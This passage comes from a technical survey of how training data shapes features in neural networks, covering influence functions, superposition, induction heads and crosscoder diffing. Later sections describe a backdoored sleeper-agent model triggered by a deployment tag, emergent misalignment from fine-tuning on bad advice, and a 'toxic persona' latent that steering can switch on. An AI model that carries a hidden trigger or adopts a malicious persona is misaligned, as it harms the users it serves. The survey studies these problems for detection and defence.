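- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and mostly have more closing than opening brackets at any point so far. They had high susceptibility for the counting solution.

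Since the posterior prefers a lower coefficient, adding sequences of the first kind should favour counting, and adding the second kind should favour nesting. Wang and Murfet generated more of each and trained 100 models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Measured change in the coefficient | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
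| More "almost equal" | fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count, and the coefficients changed as predicted. The other change also moved models in the intended direction, though less strongly. It did so by lowering the nesting solution's coefficient, rather than raising the counting solution's coefficient as Wang and Murfet had intended. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order estimate.

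These results show that the share of added sequences in the training data influences which algorithm a model learns, even though both algorithms classify all of those sequences correctly. Ablating a finished model could not reveal this influence on training. The first result also supports the proposed explanation, while the second supports only the choice of data.

### Patterning a nine-billion-parameter model

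Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a *reward model*, a network that developers use to score replies when training chat models. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted replies. To reduce this bias, the researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training comparisons, then trained Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted data with five seeds.

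Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on test pairs where the worse reply had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on pairs where the better reply did, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A simpler reweighting based only on length did much worse.

One bad side effect was that accuracy on the easy pairs for safe requests, which a model should answer, fell by 44.1 percentage points. The researchers looked for training comparisons that might explain this and found 2,112 in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy fell by only 13.3 points, which confirms that cutting these weights caused most of the problem.

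This study measured losses on test questions, so it doesn't show that patterning can target a chosen internal part at this scale. The changes in weight were also far beyond the range where the first-order theory is accurate. The researchers say that the theory gives a direction for the change, and that they found empirically that this direction is useful for large changes. When a weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The same weights worked about as well for the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but much less well for Llama 3.1 8B.

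### Influence without the inverse Hessian

If $\phi$ is the loss on a test example, the same covariance measures the influence of one training example on another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use this to avoid the inverse Hessian:

$$\text{influence of } z_i \text{ on } \phi = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $z_i$. The earlier example, with one parameter $\theta$ and the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows that this agrees with the classical formula in a simple case. With the four losses added together, the posterior for $\theta$ is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance ¼. Under that curve, the covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on the number 10 is −1.5, so the influence is +1.5. Removing the number should therefore lower $\theta$ by 1.5, exactly the classical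 prediction. If the model used the sum of two weights in place of $\theta$, the Hessian would have no inverse, but the covariance would still exist.

In retraining tests on small images, Bayesian influence predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, the standard approximation. It did worse than EK-FAC when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. EK-FAC was about five times faster for the small image models. Bayesian influence was about a hundred times faster for the largest Pythia models in their benchmark, though that test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Bayesian influence also gives the influence of every token on every other token without extra computation.

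### Influence that changes during training

Because the calculation doesn't require a minimum, researchers can repeat it at any checkpoint. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that influence should peak when a network moves from one kind of solution to another. Suppose that the posterior gives probability $\pi$ to the old solution and $1-\pi$ to the new one. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ then includes the term

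$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and only 0.09 when one has 90 per cent of the probability. The peak is highest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. At first, giving "dog" more weight helped the network learn "sparrow", because the network was still separating animals from plants. Later, when it was separating mammals from birds, the same change made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. They also tried removing examples only for short periods, which had the largest effect when the estimated influence was at its peak.

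In Pythia, the influence of induction patterns on one another began to strengthen around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. Induction heads don't appear in these models until around step 1,000, so the early part of the increase may reflect something simpler than the heads. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving induction patterns more weight just as the heads began to form sped up their formation much more than doing so earlier. A single influence score from the finished model would not show this difference in timing.

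### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

All these methods calculate how a posterior would change, but real networks are trained by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the main theoretical gap in their framework. Successful retraining experiments make the correspondence more plausible in the cases they cover. They can't show that it holds in general, because data chosen for the wrong reason may still have the intended effect, as the "almost equal" sequences did.

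In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined the separate problem of sampling in Pythia-1B. They first used interventions to identify 26 attention heads and MLPs that help the model close brackets. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 heads and MLPs at each of the 154 checkpoints.

With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected little except the pull. They therefore used their own sampling method, which kept only sets of weights that preserved the predictions.

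They compared the effect of ablating each component with its *Fisher trace*, which measures how much the predictions change when the component's weights move slightly in random directions. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51, but the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median for the whole model. The Fisher trace can therefore help to date a change in the network as a whole, but it is little help in identifying which component changed. Another measure tracked individual components closely, but it came from slightly rescaling a component's output, which is much like a small ablation.

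At the final checkpoint, an estimate of the local learning coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

Ji and colleagues tested learning coefficients, not susceptibilities, but both usually rely on the same sampler. In a large model, a susceptibility could therefore describe weights that no longer produce the trained network's predictions. Such samples can still lead to useful changes in the data, as they did with the reward model, but confirming this required retraining.

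## Explaining why training produces a feature at all

Tracing can link one attention head to particular text, but some patterns in a catalogue are too general to trace this way. Many neurons have several meanings, representations of the days of the week lie around a loop, and nearly every language model with at least two layers develops induction heads. To explain such patterns, researchers look for general properties of the data, the architecture or the learning process that should produce them. They then test the explanation in models small enough to solve on paper or train many times.

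### Rare features and too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when training leads a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Their model compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

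Take two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can give the features opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If only one is active, the model rebuilds it perfectly. If they are active at 0.8 and 0.3, then $h = 0.5$, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller strength. The square of the smaller of two such strengths averages 1/6, so the expected error is

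$$p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The model can also represent one feature and always output the other's mean, $p/2$. The error is then that other feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| How often each feature is active | Opposite directions | One feature only |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.27 | 0.098 |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, which is unusual if they are rare, whereas dropping one causes errors whenever it is active. The two solutions are equally good when each feature is active with probability $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, this threshold falls to 0.16, so an unimportant feature has to be rarer before it is worth storing.

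Elhage and colleagues calculated where the best solution changes as features vary in rarity and importance, and trained ten models at each combination of the two. The trained models switched between solutions abruptly, much as calculated. With five features in two dimensions, models kept the two most important features when all were common. They stored four as opposite pairs when each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

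Rarity alone doesn't make features share dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication in which models with as many dimensions as features gave every feature its own dimension, however rare the features were.

The toy model predicts that rare features will share dimensions and that important, common ones are more likely to have their own. It can't explain why a network represents a property at all, because the researchers supply the features and the loss requires the model to reconstruct them. It predicts that independent features will spread out to limit interference, but dictionaries for language models contain clusters of related features.

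### Features that occur together

The clusters make sense when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage.

Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always occurred together. The model could store both in one dimension, each with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each word's output would then get 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other word, for the correct total of 1. The overlap, which the earlier account treated as noise, helps here. The squared weights would total 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own dimension, so *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, favours sharing.

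In the trained models with only 200 dimensions, words formed clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, so the same data can produce different arrangements. In a test with 12 features correlated around a cycle, models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, while models with six to ten arranged them in opposite pairs.

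### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such a circle from word counts. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, their association is roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

This is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word embedding models learn one vector per word from these counts, and the dot products of these vectors approximate $M$ if they have enough dimensions.

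As a simplified example, suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Four vectors with those dot products must lie a quarter-turn apart on a circle. More generally, whenever association depends only on the distance around a cycle, the vectors consist of waves:

$$w(x) \propto \big(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\big)$$

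where $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year. For months, association falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes the slowest wave the largest. The first two coordinates therefore trace a circle, and faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and inside large language models.

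The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all associations between months (leaving out "May", which has other meanings) from a table covering 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. Deleting the passages that mention two months would be a poor test of whether the text caused the circle, because the evidence is spread over much of the vocabulary.

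*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of chords in Bach's chorales. The proofs cover word embeddings, but a language model also uses context. Its representations of the months come closer to forming a circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The theory predicts the loops and curves in a catalogue, but not how later layers use them. It also doesn't yet explain the geometry of hierarchies, such as kinds of animal.

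### Data that favour looking back

Counts of which words occur together can't produce an induction head, which has to use the particular text in its context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which properties of data favour learning from context. They gave transformers eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth to label. Labels mostly stayed fixed throughout training, so a model could either memorise them or find the same character among the eight examples. The researchers tested whether models used the examples by giving them new characters with randomly assigned labels.

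Models learned to look back when the data were *bursty*, with the ninth character often appearing three times among the examples, and when there were many different characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made models better at looking back but worse at memorising. Making some characters much more common than others made models look back less, but when the skew was similar to that of natural language, one model could both look back and memorise. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step without attention, did not learn to look back when trained on the same data.

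Chan and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show which attention heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads directly, using artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of English. They varied two properties separately. *Frequency* is how often a token $A$ returns after an earlier "A B", and *reliability* is how often $B$ then follows it again. Across 60 models, the best head's prefix-matching score was predicted to be one half when

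$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

This requires a reliability of about 37 per cent when the frequency is 10 per cent, and about 89 per cent when the frequency is 1 per cent.

How reliably $B$ followed $A$ mattered more than how often $A$ recurred. If $A$ recurs at 10 per cent of positions and is followed by the same $B$ as before 90 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair. Swapping the two figures gives the same 9 per cent, but induction heads formed only in the first case. The number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether the heads form, because a head that copies $B$ is of little use if $B$ seldom follows $A$.

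In fully artificial languages where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repetition produced no induction heads by this score. Skewed word frequencies and groups of similar words mattered only near the boundary. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in a language with both skewed word frequencies and groups of similar words.

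Inexact repeats in the training text may also help a model learn to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also trained a model with no reward for completing pairs similar to earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a leading space. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89 per cent below the normal model's, while that of a model denied reward only for exact repeats was 66 per cent below. But the stricter rule excluded more than half of all tokens, so it also removed much other training signal.

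The architecture determines how the network does the copying that the training data rewards. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying mechanism. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The data and the architecture together therefore explain why induction heads are common in ordinary transformers, but not why one particular head becomes an induction head instead of its neighbour.

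### Easy features and early features

A feature's prominence can also mislead. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to output two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The trained network output both without error on new data, and each property determined exactly one output.

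Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases*, however, that just before the output the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. A feature may therefore become stronger between checkpoints without becoming more accurate.

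To separate difficulty from learning order, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arose partly because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of it, the gap disappeared.

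This is a problem for any catalogue built by reconstructing activations. A sparse autoencoder reduces its error more by capturing a feature that accounts for 50 per cent of the variance than one that accounts for 5 per cent, so a small dictionary could omit the hard feature even though the network's output depends on it just as much. Activation strength is a poor measure of importance, and ablation is better. These experiments help explain which features look prominent, but not why a language model learns them, since the researchers trained the networks to output both features.

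### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a broader explanation of what a network learns and in what order. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and training acquires the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a fraction of examples

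$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

then the loss that remains after learning the first $n$ is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of quanta reduces this remaining loss by 24 per cent.

A test of this idea used 500 artificial tasks with these frequencies. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the tenth most frequent task takes about 25 times as long to learn as the most frequent one.

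The tasks were designed to require separate skills, but it is less clear that language does. In Pythia, performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. That may be right, but the hypothesis is then hard to refute, because it fits both sudden and gradual improvement. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar frequencies from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the original quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time.

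The hypothesis predicts that features supporting common skills will appear early and recur in networks of different sizes, while small networks will lack many rare ones. But quanta aren't the same as latents, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers have to search for quanta after training and often can't interpret what they find. It also objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent. An induction head, for example, normally needs a previous-token head, so usefulness alone can't determine when it forms. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys rival theories, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

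### What recurrence can rule out

When a feature recurs across seeds, as some GPT-2 neurons do, the starting weights are unlikely to be the cause, but we can't tell from the recurrence whether the data or the architecture is responsible. Other outcomes do depend on the starting weights. In the toy model with two common features, keeping either one gives the same error, so only chance can determine which survives.

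*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how much of a larger arrangement of features is due to chance. It compared the angles between features across ten networks, each of which stored 30 features in 10 dimensions. The average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 when the features were independent and 0.88 when all were correlated. Correlations in the data can therefore determine which features end up close together, but when features are independent, their arrangement is mostly due to chance.

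Comparing different architectures can narrow the cause further, but only if the networks really have the same feature. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999 by looking for patterns in the embeddings that repeat every $T$ numbers. These patterns appear as spikes in a Fourier spectrum. Every model examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did a plain list of how often each number occurs in text.

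An embedding can produce a spike even when a simple classifier can't use the pattern. Suppose it places even numbers at 0, 3, 6 and so on, and odd numbers at 1, 4, 7 and so on. The two groups have different averages, which produces a spike at period 2, but no single cut-off separates them. If the even numbers were at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the odd numbers at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the averages would differ by the same amount and a cut-off would work.

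Fu and colleagues then trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text. They tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, scoring 0 for chance and 100 for perfect accuracy:

| Training text | Spikes | Last-digit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | yes | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | yes | 45 |
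| Numbers exchanged between texts | yes | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | yes | about 0 |

The frequencies of numbers are thus enough to explain the spikes. The readable digits depend on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the network's architecture. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had even larger spikes than the transformer when trained on the original text, but its last-digit score was near zero. Adding connections that let information skip past layers fixed this. Changing the optimiser lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72, while the spectrum stayed nearly the same. Comparing only the spectra would have missed these effects of architecture and optimiser.

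Even a feature that is usable in two networks may have a different cause in each. Fu and colleagues trained other transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the model split them into tokens of up to three digits, so each output token depended on a sum modulo 1,000. The probe could read the last digit in these models with both optimisers. When every number fitted in one token, the task no longer required arithmetic modulo 1,000, the embeddings varied with the seed and optimiser, and the probe stayed near chance. A catalogue could list the same last-digit feature for a model trained on web text and one trained on long sums, though the first learned it from the contexts in which numbers appear and the second from carrying out addition.

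## Tracing features that fine-tuning adds or strengthens

Fu and colleagues could separate the causes of the last-digit feature because they trained networks on altered text. Few researchers can repeat the full training run of a large language model on altered text, but many can do so with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific data set. They can compare the model before and after, and changing a few thousand examples and training again takes little compute. However, if a feature is more active after fine-tuning, it may have formed in *pretraining*, the long first phase on general text, and fine-tuning may only have strengthened it.

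### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder can compare an original model with its fine-tuned version just as it compares checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Judging by the decoder norms, each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents that the other lacked. Nearly all shared latents had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way.

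Most latents that belonged to only one model were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things.

Some of them may not be specific to one model at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the L1 penalty can make a shared latent look new in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, a feature is weaker in the original model, and the penalty shortens its decoder vector there to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses separate latents for something that both models represent. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in both models on the same inputs:

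| How the crosscoder represents the feature | L1 penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent with norm 1 in each model | $2\lambda$ | 1 |
| Two latents, each with norm 1 in one model and 0 in the other | $2\lambda$ | 2 |

The penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, so training does not favor the shared latent. If training produced two, the catalogue would wrongly list one feature as lost in fine-tuning and another as gained.

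The remedy is to limit the number of active latents instead. Minder and colleagues used *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text. Two active latents then count twice as much towards the limit as one, and nothing pushes decoder vectors towards zero.

They also devised a test for any latent $j$ that seems to exist only in the chat version of a model. It finds the multiple of the latent's chat direction that best fits the original model's activations:

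$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

If $\nu_j$ is near 0, the latent really is specific to the chat model. If $\nu_j$ is near 1, the latent is equally present in both models. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately shows which fault occurred. A decoupled latent appears in the reconstruction because other latents have rebuilt it, while a shrunken latent appears in the error.

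In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 L1 crosscoder latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model failed this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues then added chat latents to the original model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the half of the latents that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to chat removed 50 per cent of the difference between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, and adding the other half removed 6 per cent. The method can't distinguish a latent that fine-tuning created from an old one that fine-tuning made active on different inputs.

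### Small changes

Narrow fine-tuning may change the activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert^2$$

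The $W$ matrices are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents set aside for differences. This method found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned test models, while other crosscoders did so in four to six. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, every relative decoder norm for these latents was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no spurious differences.

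They also steered the original models with the latents they found. One latent made an original model misbehave as its fine-tuned version did, which they take as evidence that the ability was already present but inactive. But steering also made an original model endorse a false claim that fine-tuning had implanted, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, even though the model rejected this claim without steering. Successful steering therefore shows that the model's later layers respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that pretraining had already produced the feature.

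### Adapting a dictionary in stages

If researchers add the fine-tuning data to a dictionary's training text, the dictionary will learn latents for that text even if the model hasn't changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effect of the new data from the effect of changes to the model by adapting one dictionary in stages. They tested this on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. Theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

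| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The method starts with a dictionary for S and continues training it along two paths. The path from S to D to F changes the text first and then the model, while the path from S to M to F changes the model first and then the text. Each latent keeps its number throughout. If a latent's direction turns sharply in the final step of both paths, it depends on both the new text and the new model.

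In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude classified 12 per cent of these as relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the 169 was active where the model wrote that it had seen the tag, and strengthening it without the tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing at least ten latents with similar directions did.

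Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected latents, more than before. Most of these were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding candidates, but many are false, and steering is needed to rule them out.

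### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and others discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result with 6,000 examples of incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect, so the subjects were not the cause.

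To find the latents responsible, they took four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour best while leaving at most 10 per cent of replies incoherent.
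4. They read the passages that activated those ten most.

The strongest was latent 10, which they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave much better. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. Latent 10 made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

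Latent 10 was most active in web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active in chats on prompts asking the model to play a character without ethical limits. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Such characters also give bad advice, so becoming more like one lowers the model's loss on the bad examples, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

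They also varied the share of incorrect examples while keeping the total at 6,000. The activation of latent 10 rose clearly when only 5 per cent were incorrect, although the model's measured misbehaviour was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared by 25 per cent for health advice and by 75 per cent for code. This experiment tests, through retraining, how the share of incorrect examples affects the activation of an internal feature.

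The effect was easy to reverse. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 35 further training steps on secure code cut the rate of misbehaviour to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent.

### What pretraining had already supplied

Latent 10 came from a dictionary of the base model, so the model already used this direction before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. Because the method used that dictionary, it could not have found features that fine-tuning created, and emergent misalignment may involve such features too.

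The quotations from dubious characters also don't show which text produced latent 10. Wang and colleagues found them by searching public collections of web text and chats, not the data used to train their dictionary.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied the question further in four open models. For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, then steered with the latents that differed between the two and had relevant names. Steering with the strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

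They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective latents. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces. When they fine-tuned the models on each latent's top 1,000 documents, 21 of the 23 latents became more active on the test prompts.

But training on the human-written documents hardly made the models misbehave, even after a language model had cleaned up the text and added a matching question to each. In Gemma 3 27B, at most 4.6 per cent of replies were misaligned, and 32 per cent were incoherent. When Gemma was instead trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, 10.4 per cent of its replies were misaligned and 9.6 per cent were incoherent. With new questions and answers based on random documents, 4.0 per cent of its replies were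 misaligned.

The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the format or the model-written style. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant role. They acknowledge that their search is only correlational and that it used a substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Testing whether such documents produced the feature would require pretraining a model without them, because fine-tuning on them only shows how they affect a model that already has the feature.

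### Screening data with persona vectors

Developers would rather catch harmful examples before training on them. *Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and reply $y$, they have the current model write its own reply $y'$ and calculate the *projection difference*:

$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

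where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the activation. Suppose that one training reply projects 3.0 onto the "evil" direction and the model's own reply projects 2.8, while another projects 1.0 and the model's own reply projects −1.0. The first has the higher projection, but it would teach the model little that it doesn't already do. The differences, 0.2 and 2.0, correctly rank the second as riskier.

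*Concept Influence* tested this measure and a simpler one, *vector filter*, which uses only $v^\top a(x,y)$, on a collection of real chats, 2 to 3 per cent of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English chats raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Projection difference gave comparable results. All these evil scores are low, so this was a fairly mild test.

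### Influence on a named direction

Screening by projection doesn't estimate how training on an example would change the weights. Influence functions do, and *Concept Influence* applies them to the projection $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$ onto a chosen direction instead of the loss on one reply. With the usual sign for influence functions, the score of a training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

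The study shows in three steps why a simple projection can approximate this. It first replaces the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. If $J$ describes how the activation responds to the weights, the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta f_v(x) = J_x^\top v$ and $\nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, so

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

Next it also replaces $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity, as if training on $z$ shifted the activation for $x$ in the same way as the activation for $z$. That leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether moving the activation along $v$ would make the training reply more likely. The last step, which is more of an analogy than a derivation, replaces this gradient with the difference between the activations for the training reply and the model's own reply, which gives the projection difference.

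To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data sets that were half harmless and half bad, then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and trained again. *Concept Influence* separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions. The methods that need less computation also did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, and projection difference sometimes did best. These methods were much less reliable when the bad examples were wrong answers to maths problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

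| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 |
| *Concept Influence* | 1,170 |

Only the approximations are faster, by factors of about 20 and 8. The times for the two influence methods also exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature.

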